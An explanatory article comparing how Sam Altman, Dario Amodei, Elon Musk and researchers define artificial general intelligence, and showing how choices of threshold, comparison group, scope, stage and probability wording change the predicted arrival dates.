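# How AI leaders define artificial general intelligence, and how the definition changes the predicted date

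## What must a prediction about AGI specify?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at about human level or above. "General" distinguishes it from the specialised programs that make up most of AI's history, such as chess engines and spam filters, which can each do only one job. Superintelligence, a step beyond AGI, is AI far more capable than the best humans or than all humans together. Several companies are now openly working towards AGI, and their leaders' predicted dates for it differ by a decade or more.

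Those dates are hard to compare because the one-line definition doesn't specify how wide the range of work must be, which humans set the level, or whether "able" describes a machine in a laboratory or one that has already changed how offices run. Two people with the same beliefs about the technology can name different years because they answer these questions differently.

### Where the term came from

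The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), which warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would start arms races that nuclear deterrence could not contain. Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that match or exceed the human brain "in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can take over wherever industry or the military would otherwise need a human mind. His examples were running a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane, analysing intelligence and planning a battle. The machines had to be able to replace people in such work, but they did not have to be conscious or copy the brain's design.

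Few people adopted the phrase, and a second group later came up with it independently. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Ben Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", but he knew it would annoy people, so he emailed friends to ask for a better one. Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it, but he preferred it to the alternatives. "Strong AI", the futurist Ray Kurzweil's term, implied that everyone else's systems were weak, and the philosopher John Searle had already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. Goertzel didn't hear about Gubrud until some years later.

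For a while, only a small and unfashionable circle of researchers used the term AGI. *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026) describes how they had held on through the lean years of the 1990s, when, Goertzel told Musser, people took anyone who talked of building thinking machines for "a nutcase". These researchers did not agree on a definition and did not much mind. Wang and Goertzel, introducing a volume on the foundations of the field, wrote that the precise definition of AGI was part of what the field studied, and that different approaches might lead to different conceptions of it. Leaving the definition open is reasonable in a research programme, where a shared direction matters more than a fixed endpoint, but it is a poor basis for predicting when AGI will arrive.

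Companies then adopted the term. JPT's *DeepMind and Google* opens with Demis Hassabis on a conference stage by San Francisco Bay in August 2010, hesitating before he said "AGI." Google later bought DeepMind, the company he founded to build it. OpenAI wrote the term into its mission statement. In Musser's account, by September 2026 the term had guided trillions of dollars of investment and its meaning had shifted. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, or are really asking whether the machine is conscious.

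### Generality and level of ability

A prediction that slides from AGI to superintelligence confuses how many kinds of task a system can handle with how well it handles them. A pocket calculator, in Musser's example, is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text) were general even though they were barely articulate, because predicting text well takes grammar and much knowledge about the world, and people could ask them about almost anything.

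Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind that proposes "Levels of AGI", turned the distinction into a grid. Its columns are narrow and general. Its rows grade performance, mostly against adults who have the skill in question:

- "Emerging" means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human.
- "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
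- "Expert" means at least the 90th percentile.
- "Exceptional", which the team first called "Virtuoso", means at least the 99th.
- "Superhuman" means better than everyone.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is narrow and sits near the top. ChatGPT, as it stood in September 2023, went into the general column at the lowest AI grade, because it wrote short essays and simple code competently but was weak at most other things, mathematics included. (The calculator does not count as AI here at all. The grid has a row for ordinary software.)

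A system earns a grade by reaching it on *most* tasks, so its grade depends on what share of tasks counts as "most". For example, a system tested on ten tasks might reach the 95th percentile of skilled adults on six of them, the 60th on two and the 20th on the last two. That system is Expert if "most" means more than half, but not even Competent if it means nine in ten, because it clears the 50th percentile on only eight tasks.

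The example also shows that the two measurements are not fully independent. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level, so the range shrinks as the target rises. The imaginary system covers eight tasks out of ten at the 50th percentile, six at the 90th and none at the 99th. A claim that it is "general" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a level.

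Breadth also comes in degrees. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, set out five levels of it, the highest being a system that can do the full range of human cognitive tasks in every domain. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares the grading schemes, reports their criticism that the DeepMind grid makes generality a yes-or-no property. The criticism seems fair when predicting when AGI will arrive, since the interesting systems can do more than one task but not all of them. However, the top level may be a strange threshold for AGI. Goertzel himself thought "general" a problematic word, because every real intelligence is better at some kinds of problem than others.

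### Five things a dated prediction must fix

Suppose a forecast says, "AI will outdo most accountants by 2028." It names a job and a year, but people would still disagree at the start of 2029 about whether it had come true, because it leaves each of the following at least partly unspecified.

The *threshold* is the level of ability that counts as success. "By 2028 an AI will make fewer errors in a set of company accounts than nine accountants in ten" specifies a threshold. The original sentence specifies one only partly, because "outdo" could mean making fewer mistakes, finishing sooner or charging less. A system might charge less than accountants two years before it makes fewer mistakes than they do. Raising the threshold from the median to the 90th percentile can also make the predicted date later, even if the forecaster's beliefs about AI stay the same.

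The *comparison group* is the set of humans the AI is compared with. "By 2028 AI will prepare a company's tax return better than the average adult" is a very weak claim, because the average adult has never prepared one. Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing systems only with people who have the skill, so the standard for English prose is fluent, literate adults. The group therefore changes with each task: lawyers for contracts, nurses for triage, translators for Portuguese. No single person is at the median of all those groups, so a machine that was only Competent at every task would have a breadth that no human has. Other definitions are stricter and require AI to match the best professionals in virtually every cognitive field.

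*Scope* is the list of tasks that count. "By 2028 AI will do everything an accountant does at a screen" leaves out counting stock in the warehouse. The largest choice is whether to include physical work. Morris and colleagues say that physical ability adds to a system's generality but is not a precondition for AGI. They note that one test others have proposed, working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, would need a robot. A forecaster who thinks that robots lag far behind software will give a much later date if physical work counts. Morris and colleagues do require the ability to learn new tasks and to know when to ask a human for help, which a list of office tasks could easily omit.

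The *stage* is the event the date is for. The prediction "By 2028 accounting firms will employ half as many people because of AI" is about firms, clients and regulators as well as software, so it could be wrong even if the software were superb.

Finally, a prediction must specify a *probability*. "AI could outdo most accountants by 2028" differs from the original forecast by one word but commits the speaker to far less.

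Stage and probability need a closer look, because ordinary speech hides both.

### Existing, in use, or changing the economy

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, treats AGI as a family of related concepts and distinguishes three events that people might mean when they predict its arrival. First, a system with AGI-level capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Outsiders may not know, and even the company may find it hard to be sure, because tests of narrow tasks do not establish broad ability in the real world. Second, organisations build the capability into products and workflows that many people use. Third, it begins to affect productivity, labour markets, national security or the balance of power between states.

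The gaps between these events can be long. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. RAND's researchers do not expect AI simply to repeat this pattern. Software reaches users over the internet almost at once, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. A capable enough AI might also help with its own adoption. But the law or a company's own caution can delay the use of a system that already works.

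An AI researcher might predict AGI by 2030 while an economist predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both may be right, even though they seem to disagree, because the researcher is predicting when a system will exist and the economist is predicting when it will affect the economy.

This is correct, but it reconciles the two forecasts only for someone who accepts a gap of about fifteen years between a machine that can do the work and a visible effect on the labour market. Electrification took much longer than that to spread, while ChatGPT spread far faster. Anyone who expects businesses to adopt AGI within five years of its arrival has to think that one of the two forecasts is wrong. Sorting predictions by stage therefore removes a confusion, and sometimes reveals a real disagreement about how fast technology spreads.

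Morris and colleagues would apply the term AGI only to the first event, when a system can do the tasks. They argue that requiring machines to have replaced workers would make the definition depend on legal, ethical and social hurdles unrelated to the machines' ability. RAND's researchers are less strict about which stage people choose, as long as they state it, because different decisions depend on different stages. A dangerous capability can matter before anyone sells it, whereas education policymakers have time to watch the job market. In policy exercises from 2024 that RAND reports, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

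### "Could arrive by" and "will probably arrive by"

Suppose a forecaster has settled on a threshold, a comparison group, a scope and a stage. She thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of AGI by 2029, a 50 per cent chance by 2036 and an 80 per cent chance by 2050. The remaining 20 per cent covers later dates and the possibility that AGI never arrives. Her median date is 2036, the year by which she thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. From this one forecast she can truthfully say both "AGI could arrive by 2029" and "AGI will probably arrive by 2037", although the dates are eight years apart.

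The two predictions also differ in what would count against them. Reaching the end of 2037 without AGI would count against the second, but reaching the end of 2029 without it would not count against the first, because she gave that outcome a 90% chance.

*Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a review of psychological research on how people use verbs such as "will" and "can", describes a question about batteries that lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours in a test. People say that a battery *will* last 1.5 hours but *can* last 3.5, so they use "can" for the far end of the range. For an arrival date, the far end is presumably the earliest year. *Can > Will* (Teigen and Filkukova, 2013) reports that listeners wrongly believe these extreme predictions of what can happen to be probable.

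Replacing "could" with "likely" does not fix this. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) starts from the finding that readers attach different numbers to phrases such as "very likely", and often ignore official tables of what the phrases mean. Experts also disagree. In a Scottish study, *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50 per cent or less, and one of them put it at 8 slopes in 100, possibly because a 10 per cent chance of an avalanche feels high. Some people who talk about AGI may feel the same way about it, in which case their "likely by 2030" might stand for almost any number. The study was small and concerned a different field, but a prediction about AGI should still give a percentage, since doing so is easy and removes the ambiguity.

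A forecast given as a percentage can also depend on a condition. Sarma and colleagues say their analysis largely assumes that investment and technical progress continue, and that a technical plateau, tighter credit or new regulation could end this trend. Suppose the forecaster's 50 per cent for 2036 rests on the same assumption. Suppose she also sees a 20 per cent chance that investment will not continue, in which case she would give AGI only a 10 per cent chance by 2036. Her overall probability is then 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10, or 42 per cent, so her median date is later than the 2036 she announced.

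## What does Sam Altman mean by AGI?

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. OpenAI has had a written definition of AGI since 2018, but Altman rarely uses it when discussing how close AGI is. In January 2025 he called AGI "a very sloppy term", in December 2025 he suggested that AI had already passed that point, and in August 2026 he predicted AGI for the end of that year.

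### The charter definition, phrase by phrase

OpenAI's charter, which sets out the company's principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web covered the charter on 10 April 2018 in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines*. The definition is demanding in one respect, because a machine that only equals people would not qualify. Otherwise it is loose enough that two honest readers could date AGI years apart.

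"Highly autonomous" excludes a chatbot that waits for its next instruction. The phrase doesn't specify how long the system must work alone or whether it must choose its own projects. A system that needs supervision differs from one that its owner chooses to supervise. For example, a bank's AI might be able to approve loans autonomously even if the bank has a clerk sign every decision.

OpenAI's definition uses the plural "systems", though TIME quoted it in January 2025 as "a highly autonomous system". The singular requires one system to be good at most work, but a thousand specialist programs, such as one for tax returns and another for X-rays, might together meet the plural definition even though none of them is general. OpenAI presumably didn't intend that, since the G in AGI stands for "general".

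"Outperform humans" doesn't specify which humans. It might mean beating a typical paralegal or the best one in the country. Like "outdo" in the accountant forecast, it might also refer to quality, speed or cost.

The charter has no rule for whether "most" economically valuable work means most tasks, jobs, hours or pay, and the choice can change whether a system counts as AGI. In an economy of 100 people who work equal hours, for example, 40 might work in offices at $50 an hour and 60 in care, cleaning and building at $20. An AI that outperformed all the office staff and nobody else would cover 40 per cent of the hours but 62.5 per cent of the pay ($2,000 of the $3,200 paid each hour), so it would be AGI if work is measured by pay but not if it is measured by hours. The words "economically valuable" perhaps favour measuring by pay.

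The 60 workers in care, cleaning and building plainly do valuable work, and the charter does not exempt physical jobs. Altman expects robots to lag. In a 2026 podcast, he said that robots would have their "ChatGPT moment" in two to three years, according to 龙's Chinese summary, *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. If he is right and physical work counts, the charter's AGI would arrive no earlier than about 2028, unless work at a screen already makes up more than half of all valuable work.

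The kinds of work that are economically valuable also change over time. Once software can do bookkeeping cheaply, bookkeeping makes up less of what the economy pays for, and people move into other jobs. An AI might therefore outperform humans at most of the work that was valuable in 2018, but never at most of the work that is valuable when the AI is in use.

OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with the right values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Applying that trigger requires first deciding what would count as AGI.

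### How Altman has used the term

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, departs from the charter's wording. It defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" and doesn't mention autonomy or work. A system could easily meet one definition but not the other. For example, a system that is smarter than nearly everyone in conversation but loses track of a week-long project would arguably meet the 2023 definition but not the 2018 one.

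In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had begun tracking its progress on a five-level scale. At the first level, AI can hold a conversation. At the second it can reason through problems about as well as a person with a doctorate, and at the third it can act on a user's behalf for days at a time. At the fourth it can help with invention, and at the fifth it can do the work of a whole organisation. Unlike the DeepMind grid, which ranks performance, the scale ranks kinds of activity. Its order implies that the abilities will arrive in that sequence, and none of the levels is called AGI.

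In a January 2025 interview with Bloomberg, Altman called AGI "a very sloppy term" and said that each of OpenAI's five levels would count as AGI to some people. His own rough test was whether an AI could do what very skilled people in important jobs do. This is at least the third definition to come from OpenAI or its chief executive, and it compares AI with more highly skilled people than OpenAI's charter requires.

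TIME reported that he wrote on his blog in the same month that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He did not say which traditional understanding he meant. Some of his admirers concluded that OpenAI already had AGI, and Fortune (2025) reported that he told them to cut their expectations "100x".

In August 2025 Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term". Four months later, Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* quoted him as saying on a podcast that "we never defined that", an odd remark given that OpenAI's charter contains a definition. He proposed that everyone agree that AGI "kinda went whooshing by", and added, "okay, fine, we built AGIs." He was suggesting that people treat AGI as already built so that they could move on to another subject, which is weaker than claiming that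 it has been built.

In February 2026, Altman told Forbes that OpenAI "basically" had built AGI. Days later he withdrew the remark, saying he meant it as a "spiritual" statement, not a literal one. Later that month in New Delhi, he said AGI was "pretty close at this point", according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close* (2026). In the podcast that 龙 summarised, he said AGI was "very close" and that GPT-5.6, then one of OpenAI's latest models, was approaching the threshold.

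In April 2026, Altman rewrote the company's principles. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restates the mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, but leaves out the definition of AGI. The term appears 12 times in the charter and twice in the new document. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) summed up the change as "Less AGI, more power question", since the new principles contain much more about who will control AI.

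Altman then told TIME that he expected OpenAI to have, by the end of 2026, an internal system that it would call AGI (Heath, 2026, *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*, as reported in eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset*). A week later OpenAI launched a model called Astra, and his colleague Greg Brockman welcomed journalists to "the AGI era" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

In November, an interviewer at an event held by the news company Semafor asked Altman whether OpenAI had achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly does the research that produces more capable AI. *奥特曼宣布AGI已实现* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reported that he compared it to AGI, saying nobody could draw a clear line between not having it and suddenly having it. A clip of this went viral as an announcement that OpenAI had achieved AGI, which was nearly the opposite of his point. He was much firmer about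 AI that designs its own successors without human supervision, which he said OpenAI had "absolutely not" reached.

### The goals he offers instead

In December 2025, Altman proposed that everyone treat AGI as already reached, and he suggested a definition of superintelligence. A system would qualify when it could do a better job than any person, even one using AI, as President of the United States, chief executive of a major company or head of a very large laboratory.

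The last condition makes this a very high threshold. A president with an AI adviser could govern as well as the AI by following all of its advice, so the AI alone would do better only if the president made things worse, for instance by overruling good advice or taking too long. It would be hard to know when an AI had crossed this threshold, since voters can't agree on which past presidents did a good job, even with the whole record available. Altman also doesn't always distinguish AGI from superintelligence. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, he describes what the company is trying to build as "very capable AI, AGI, superintelligence".

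His other substitute is easier to check. Asked during an October 2025 livestream when AGI would happen, Altman said the term had become "hugely overloaded". He said OpenAI would rather build "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, and define what that meant, than "satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI" (TechRadar, *OpenAI roadmap revealed*). He also gave an earlier goal of an "intern-level" research assistant by September 2026. He committed only mildly to both goals, calling them "plausible" (Ammon News, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026, reposted from Engadget).

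An automated researcher is much narrower than AGI because it has to be good at only one occupation. But OpenAI employs AI researchers, so it can observe how their work changes. Their occupation also matters more than most, because AI that does AI research might speed up everything else. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expect such AI to determine the pace of progress within a few years.

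OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached the first goal, and three weeks later Altman told a conference of developers, "We now have an AI research intern" (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as an AI that does clearly specified research jobs under human direction, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. It also reports that by mid-August the coding agents (AI programs that write and run software) used by OpenAI's researchers were working 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices. However, on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was still a minimal part of what the agents produced.

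This doesn't contradict the announcement, because the definition includes human direction, but it does mean that the intern is not obviously "highly autonomous" in the charter's sense, even in the field OpenAI has worked hardest to automate. OpenAI also set the goal, defined it and measured the result, so outsiders have to take the result partly on trust.

OpenAI has softened the wording of its 2028 goal. In October 2025, Altman spoke of a "true" and "legitimate" AI researcher. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki wrote that by March 2028 OpenAI "may have a significant fraction of our research" done by AI systems working alongside its staff. AI could meet that description by doing a third of the research, even if no system was what most people would call a researcher. In September, OpenAI was again aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028, but one that works "under human supervision".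 Caution explains the softer wording at least as well as doubts about the technology do. OpenAI concedes in the same post that it does not know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, and Altman said at the Semafor event that the company could have gone further but had chosen to slow down.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed how often the new phrase "recursive self-improvement" was appearing and called it OpenAI's "new AGI". The comparison has some merit, and Altman's remark in November suggests that the new term has the same problem as AGI.

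### His forecasts and the charter

Altman has made several dated or nearly dated forecasts, and hardly any of them are about the charter's AGI.

Altman volunteered his earliest wrong prediction in an August 2026 interview, highlights of which the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 published as *奥特曼最新采访* (2026). He recalled expecting GPT-4, released in 2023, to overturn the software industry at once. Instead, people kept buying from the same companies and using the same tools, which he attributed to the economy's "enormous inertia". He concluded that everyone had been too optimistic about timing. In RAND's terms, he had predicted how soon an existing system would affect the economy and had allowed almost no time for people to adopt it.

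He made a similar forecast in January 2025. According to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI thinks it knows how to build artificial general intelligence*, he wrote that the first AI agents may "join the workforce" that year and materially affect what companies produce. The word "may" makes this nearly impossible to refute, but OpenAI's own figures suggest that it was early. At the start of 2026 the median OpenAI researcher, who had better access to agents than almost anyone, used them only modestly. The total running time of agents in the research organisation did not exceed human working time until June.

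In September 2025 Altman told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be "very surprised" if by 2030 there were no models able to do things that people cannot. He could also "easily imagine" AI doing 30 to 40 per cent of the economy's present tasks in the "not very distant future" (Fortune, 2025). The 2030 forecast is about abilities that humans lack, which the charter's definition does not require. A model might prove theorems beyond any mathematician and still manage an office poorly. The figure of 30 to 40 per cent is much closer to the charter's subject, and it refers to a fixed set of tasks, those done today. But an AI that could do only that share of the work would fall short of the charter's "most".

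Two of Altman's longer forecasts have not yet come due. Windows Central reports that in 2024 he predicted AGI within five years, or by 2029, with surprisingly little effect on society. He has also said that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, according to Fortune. That phrase covers a wide range, since two thousand days is about five and a half years and three thousand is more than eight.

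The forecast to TIME has the nearest deadline and is the hardest to check, because it concerns a system inside OpenAI that outsiders may never see. It also depends on what OpenAI would call that system, so the company could fulfil the forecast just by announcing that it has AGI. In the same interview, Altman said he expected Astra to be the first model to invent new things "in a way that matters", which he called "a very AGI-like thing". Invention is the fourth of OpenAI's five levels, but the charter doesn't mention it, and most paid work involves very little of it. If OpenAI announces an internal AGI before the new year, that alone will not show that AI outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

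### Did he lower the bar, or was there never one?

In December 2024, Alex Heath thought Altman was lowering his standard for AGI. Heath's article for The Verge, *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*, contrasted OpenAI's 2023 promise that AGI could "elevate humanity" with Altman's new guess that AGI would arrive sooner than most people think and "matter much less".

What Altman said a year later supports Heath. In September 2025 he was still imagining AI that did 30 to 40 per cent of tasks, but by December he was saying that AGI had already gone by. Under the charter definition, both statements could be true only if AI could already outperform people at most valuable work but hardly anyone used it for that. Altman's point about inertia makes a gap between ability and use plausible, though this one would be huge. He also changed the order of events. In 2018 OpenAI wrote that AI would have a broad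 effect on society *before* AGI, whereas in Altman's December 2025 account AGI came first and had yet to change the world much. He now expects superintelligence to have the dramatic effects that OpenAI once expected from AGI.

Altman's defence is that the change is gradual and never had a clear line. OpenAI made a similar point in February 2023, nearly two years before Heath's article, when it wrote that the first AGI would be "just a point along the continuum of intelligence". OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, admits that the company used to picture AGI as a single moment when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world, and now sees a series of increasingly useful systems. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gives a technical reason for the lack of a clear line. It argues that AI can become very useful or very dangerous by surpassing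 enough human abilities, without matching all of them, and that the more it surpasses, the harder it becomes to tell how capable it is overall.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns about the dangers of superintelligence, published a critical reply, *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*. In a section headed "AI timelines doublespeak", MIRI complains that OpenAI's messages about the expected pace of development are confusing and asks what "continuous" is supposed to mean.

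MIRI has a point, because a gradual change can still cross a line. Children grow gradually, but parents can still say in which month a daughter passed a metre and a half. OpenAI could have picked a list of occupations, a percentile and a permitted amount of supervision, and then reported when its systems met that standard. The line would have been somewhat arbitrary, as a metre and a half is. Gradual progress explains why nobody noticed a great moment, but not why OpenAI never made its definition precise enough to use. And if AGI has no line, it makes little sense to predict that a system will cross it by the end of 2026.

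Heath's explanation doesn't fit the whole record either. If Altman had simply lowered his standard for AGI, he would have kept saying it had been reached. Instead, he said in December 2025 that it had already passed, wavered for a few days in February, and then spoke of it as still to come for most of 2026. He has also changed his mind about whether we have reached the "singularity", his newer word for a point at which AI progress becomes too fast for people to follow. In July 2026 he said, "We're now, like, in the singularity" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). In December he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, 2026). AI did not get worse in those five months, so Altman seems to use these words for how momentous things feel at the time. His dates for them deserve much less weight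 than his date for an automated researcher, which is a prediction about a specific job and month.

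## Do Dario Amodei and Elon Musk predict the same thing?

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, avoids the term AGI. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI, has given dates for at least three different levels of ability. Lists of AGI predictions often put both men under "2026 or 2027", an entry that fits neither man well.

Amodei's prediction appears under different labels in different lists. In October 2024 he wrote that the system he described could come as early as 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* presented this as a date for AGI, while Glenn Lockwood, whose website collects such predictions, recorded it as a date for superintelligence. Both labels are defensible given Amodei's description of the system.

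### What Amodei means by "powerful AI"

Amodei's description of "powerful AI" comes from his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He avoided the term "AGI" because he found it imprecise and thought it had gathered too much hype and science-fiction baggage. He also listed six properties of powerful AI, which makes his forecast more precise. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay on the risks of AI, repeats the description in full.

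Amodei says the system must be "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It should be able to prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch. As in the DeepMind grid, the comparison group changes with the field, but Amodei compares the system with the very best people in each field, not just skilled ones. No human would qualify, since a laureate in chemistry is rarely also a great novelist. Amodei doesn't specify how many fields "most" means, so a system weak only at fiction might pass.

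The AI must also have everything a person working remotely has: text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It must use them to order materials, direct experiments, make videos and give people instructions, all better than the most capable humans in the world. This condition is stricter than it looks because it covers routine office work as well as science.

Amodei's system must be able to take on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and finish them alone, as a smart employee would, asking for clarification when necessary. This is more specific than OpenAI's charter, which doesn't say how long "highly autonomous" work must last. In January 2026 AI was well short of this standard. Amodei cites METR, a group that tests AI systems, which had found that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50 per cent reliability. Two working weeks are 80 hours, or 20 times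 as long, so this time horizon would have to double a little over four times, or about every five and a half months to get there in two years. Even then the system would fail half of its two-week tasks, which few employers would accept.

Powerful AI has no body of its own, but it can operate existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. It could therefore run an automated chemistry lab, but it couldn't fix a leaking pipe unless someone had already built a robot that could.

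The last two properties are about running many copies of the model. The hardware used to train it must be able to run millions, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, except when it has to wait for the physical world. The copies must be able to work on unrelated tasks or collaborate on one. A million copies at those speeds would do the work of 10 to 100 million people, which explains Amodei's summary of the list as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In the 2026 essay he imagines a country of 50 million.

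The number of copies that can run is separate from how clever each copy is. If a company built a machine that outdid every Nobel laureate but needed a whole data centre to run one copy, most people would call it AGI, and many would call it superintelligence. It would not meet Amodei's definition of powerful AI, because too few copies could run at once.

### Amodei's dates and how sure he is

In an October 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 but might take "much longer". In a January 2026 essay, he wrote that it could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further. He thought there was "a decent chance" that it would arrive in one to two years and "a very strong chance" that it would arrive within the next few years. His earliest date had therefore moved from 2026 to the start of 2027, a slip of up to a year in fifteen months.

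Amodei argues mainly by extrapolating from past progress. Anthropic's founders were among the first to document scaling laws, the finding that AI improves predictably at almost every measured skill as developers add computing power and training tasks. By January 2026, some of the strongest engineers Amodei knew were handing over almost all their coding to AI, which had struggled with primary-school arithmetic three years earlier. He argues that if the trend continues, AI will beat humans at essentially everything within a few years. He also expects AI to speed up its own development, a point on which he and Demis Hassabis disagreed at Davos that month.

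In a February interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei put the chance of a country of geniuses within ten years at 90 per cent. He attributed about half of the remaining 10 per cent to upheavals, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed the factories making advanced chips, and the other half to the difficulty of training models on tasks that are hard to verify. Developers can automatically reward a model when its program passes tests, but they have no such check for a plan to reach Mars, a discovery as fundamental as CRISPR gene editing, or a novel.

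Amodei expected success at end-to-end software engineering, where checking is easier, in one or two years. Patel suggested that this distinction showed a lack of faith in the models' ability to generalise. Amodei replied that the models were already carrying skills over from tasks that can be verified to tasks that can't, which was why he was "almost sure".

He also called it "crazy" to say that powerful AI won't exist by 2035. But a 90 per cent chance by early 2036 is compatible with either a 20 per cent or a 70 per cent chance by the end of 2027. The essay's case for the earlier date rests on the phrase "a decent chance", which readers might take to mean anything from one in five to better than even.

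Amodei is much clearer than Musk about which stage he is predicting. He gives a date for when the system will exist, and expects many of its effects on society to take a few years longer. He can therefore predict AI more capable than everyone in one to two years, but allow one to five years for it to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Fortune (2026) reported that he was also unsure how many years would pass between the country of geniuses and "the trillions in revenue". He gave this uncertainty as his reason for spending less aggressively on computing than some competitors, since a slight miscalculation could ruin Anthropic. This is decent evidence that he takes the distinction seriously.

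In September 2026 Amodei told CBS News that AI's "exponential" growth was a warning sign and that the industry needed to slow down (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, 2026). His forecast assumes the trend continues, so if companies follow his advice, powerful AI could arrive later than he predicted even if he was right about the technology.

### Musk's three thresholds

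Musk's forecasts are about AI that can do all digital work, AI that is smarter than any one human, and AI that is smarter than all humans together. He doesn't always make clear which one he means.

On 31 August 2026 he wrote that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to do "anything digital" at a superhuman level, excluding work that requires "shaping atoms". Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* (2026) took this to include coding, research, writing, legal work and design. The prediction covers anything a person can do with a computer, and "superhuman" means AI would have to do it better than people.

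In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI smarter than any one human would arrive "probably around the end of next year", meaning the end of 2025. At Davos in January 2026, he said it could happen by the end of 2026 (Mehta, 2026, *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*).

"Smarter than any one human" could be a much easier standard to meet than Amodei's Nobel standard, though the two sound similar. Suppose a physicist, a biologist and a novelist each score 95 out of 100 in their own field and 50 in the other two, for an average of 65. A machine that scores 80 in all three fields has a higher average than any of them, so it is arguably smarter than any one human. But it is worse than each of them in their own field, so it fails Amodei's test in all three.

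Musk's highest threshold compares AI with all humans combined. In April 2024 he predicted that the "total amount of sort of sentient compute" in AI would probably exceed that of all humans in five years, or by 2029. He gave The Economist a similar forecast in July 2026. According to *Elon Musk on AI*, a summary by the forum user SmokingJoe (2026), he predicted that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in roughly five years, or around 2031. The headline of Ingham (2026), *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*, omits "the sum of", so it sounds like a forecast about AI surpassing individual humans, which Musk had said could happen about four and a half years sooner.

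The total intelligence of machines also depends on how many there are. Ten billion copies of a program no more intelligent than an average clerk might exceed the combined intelligence of the world's eight billion people, even if none of the copies could do original science. Musk's reasoning in 2024 was also largely about quantity. He thought the amount of AI hardware was growing at least tenfold every year, and perhaps tenfold every nine months or less. Over five years, the first rate would multiply the hardware by 100,000 and the second by about 4.6 million.

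At those rates, AI hardware should have grown about 180-fold to 1,000-fold from April 2024 to July 2026, and AI should have been much closer to matching humanity's total. But Musk still said that was five years away. Either the hardware grew more slowly than he expected, or he now thinks the total is harder to match, or he uses "five years" to mean a fairly long time.

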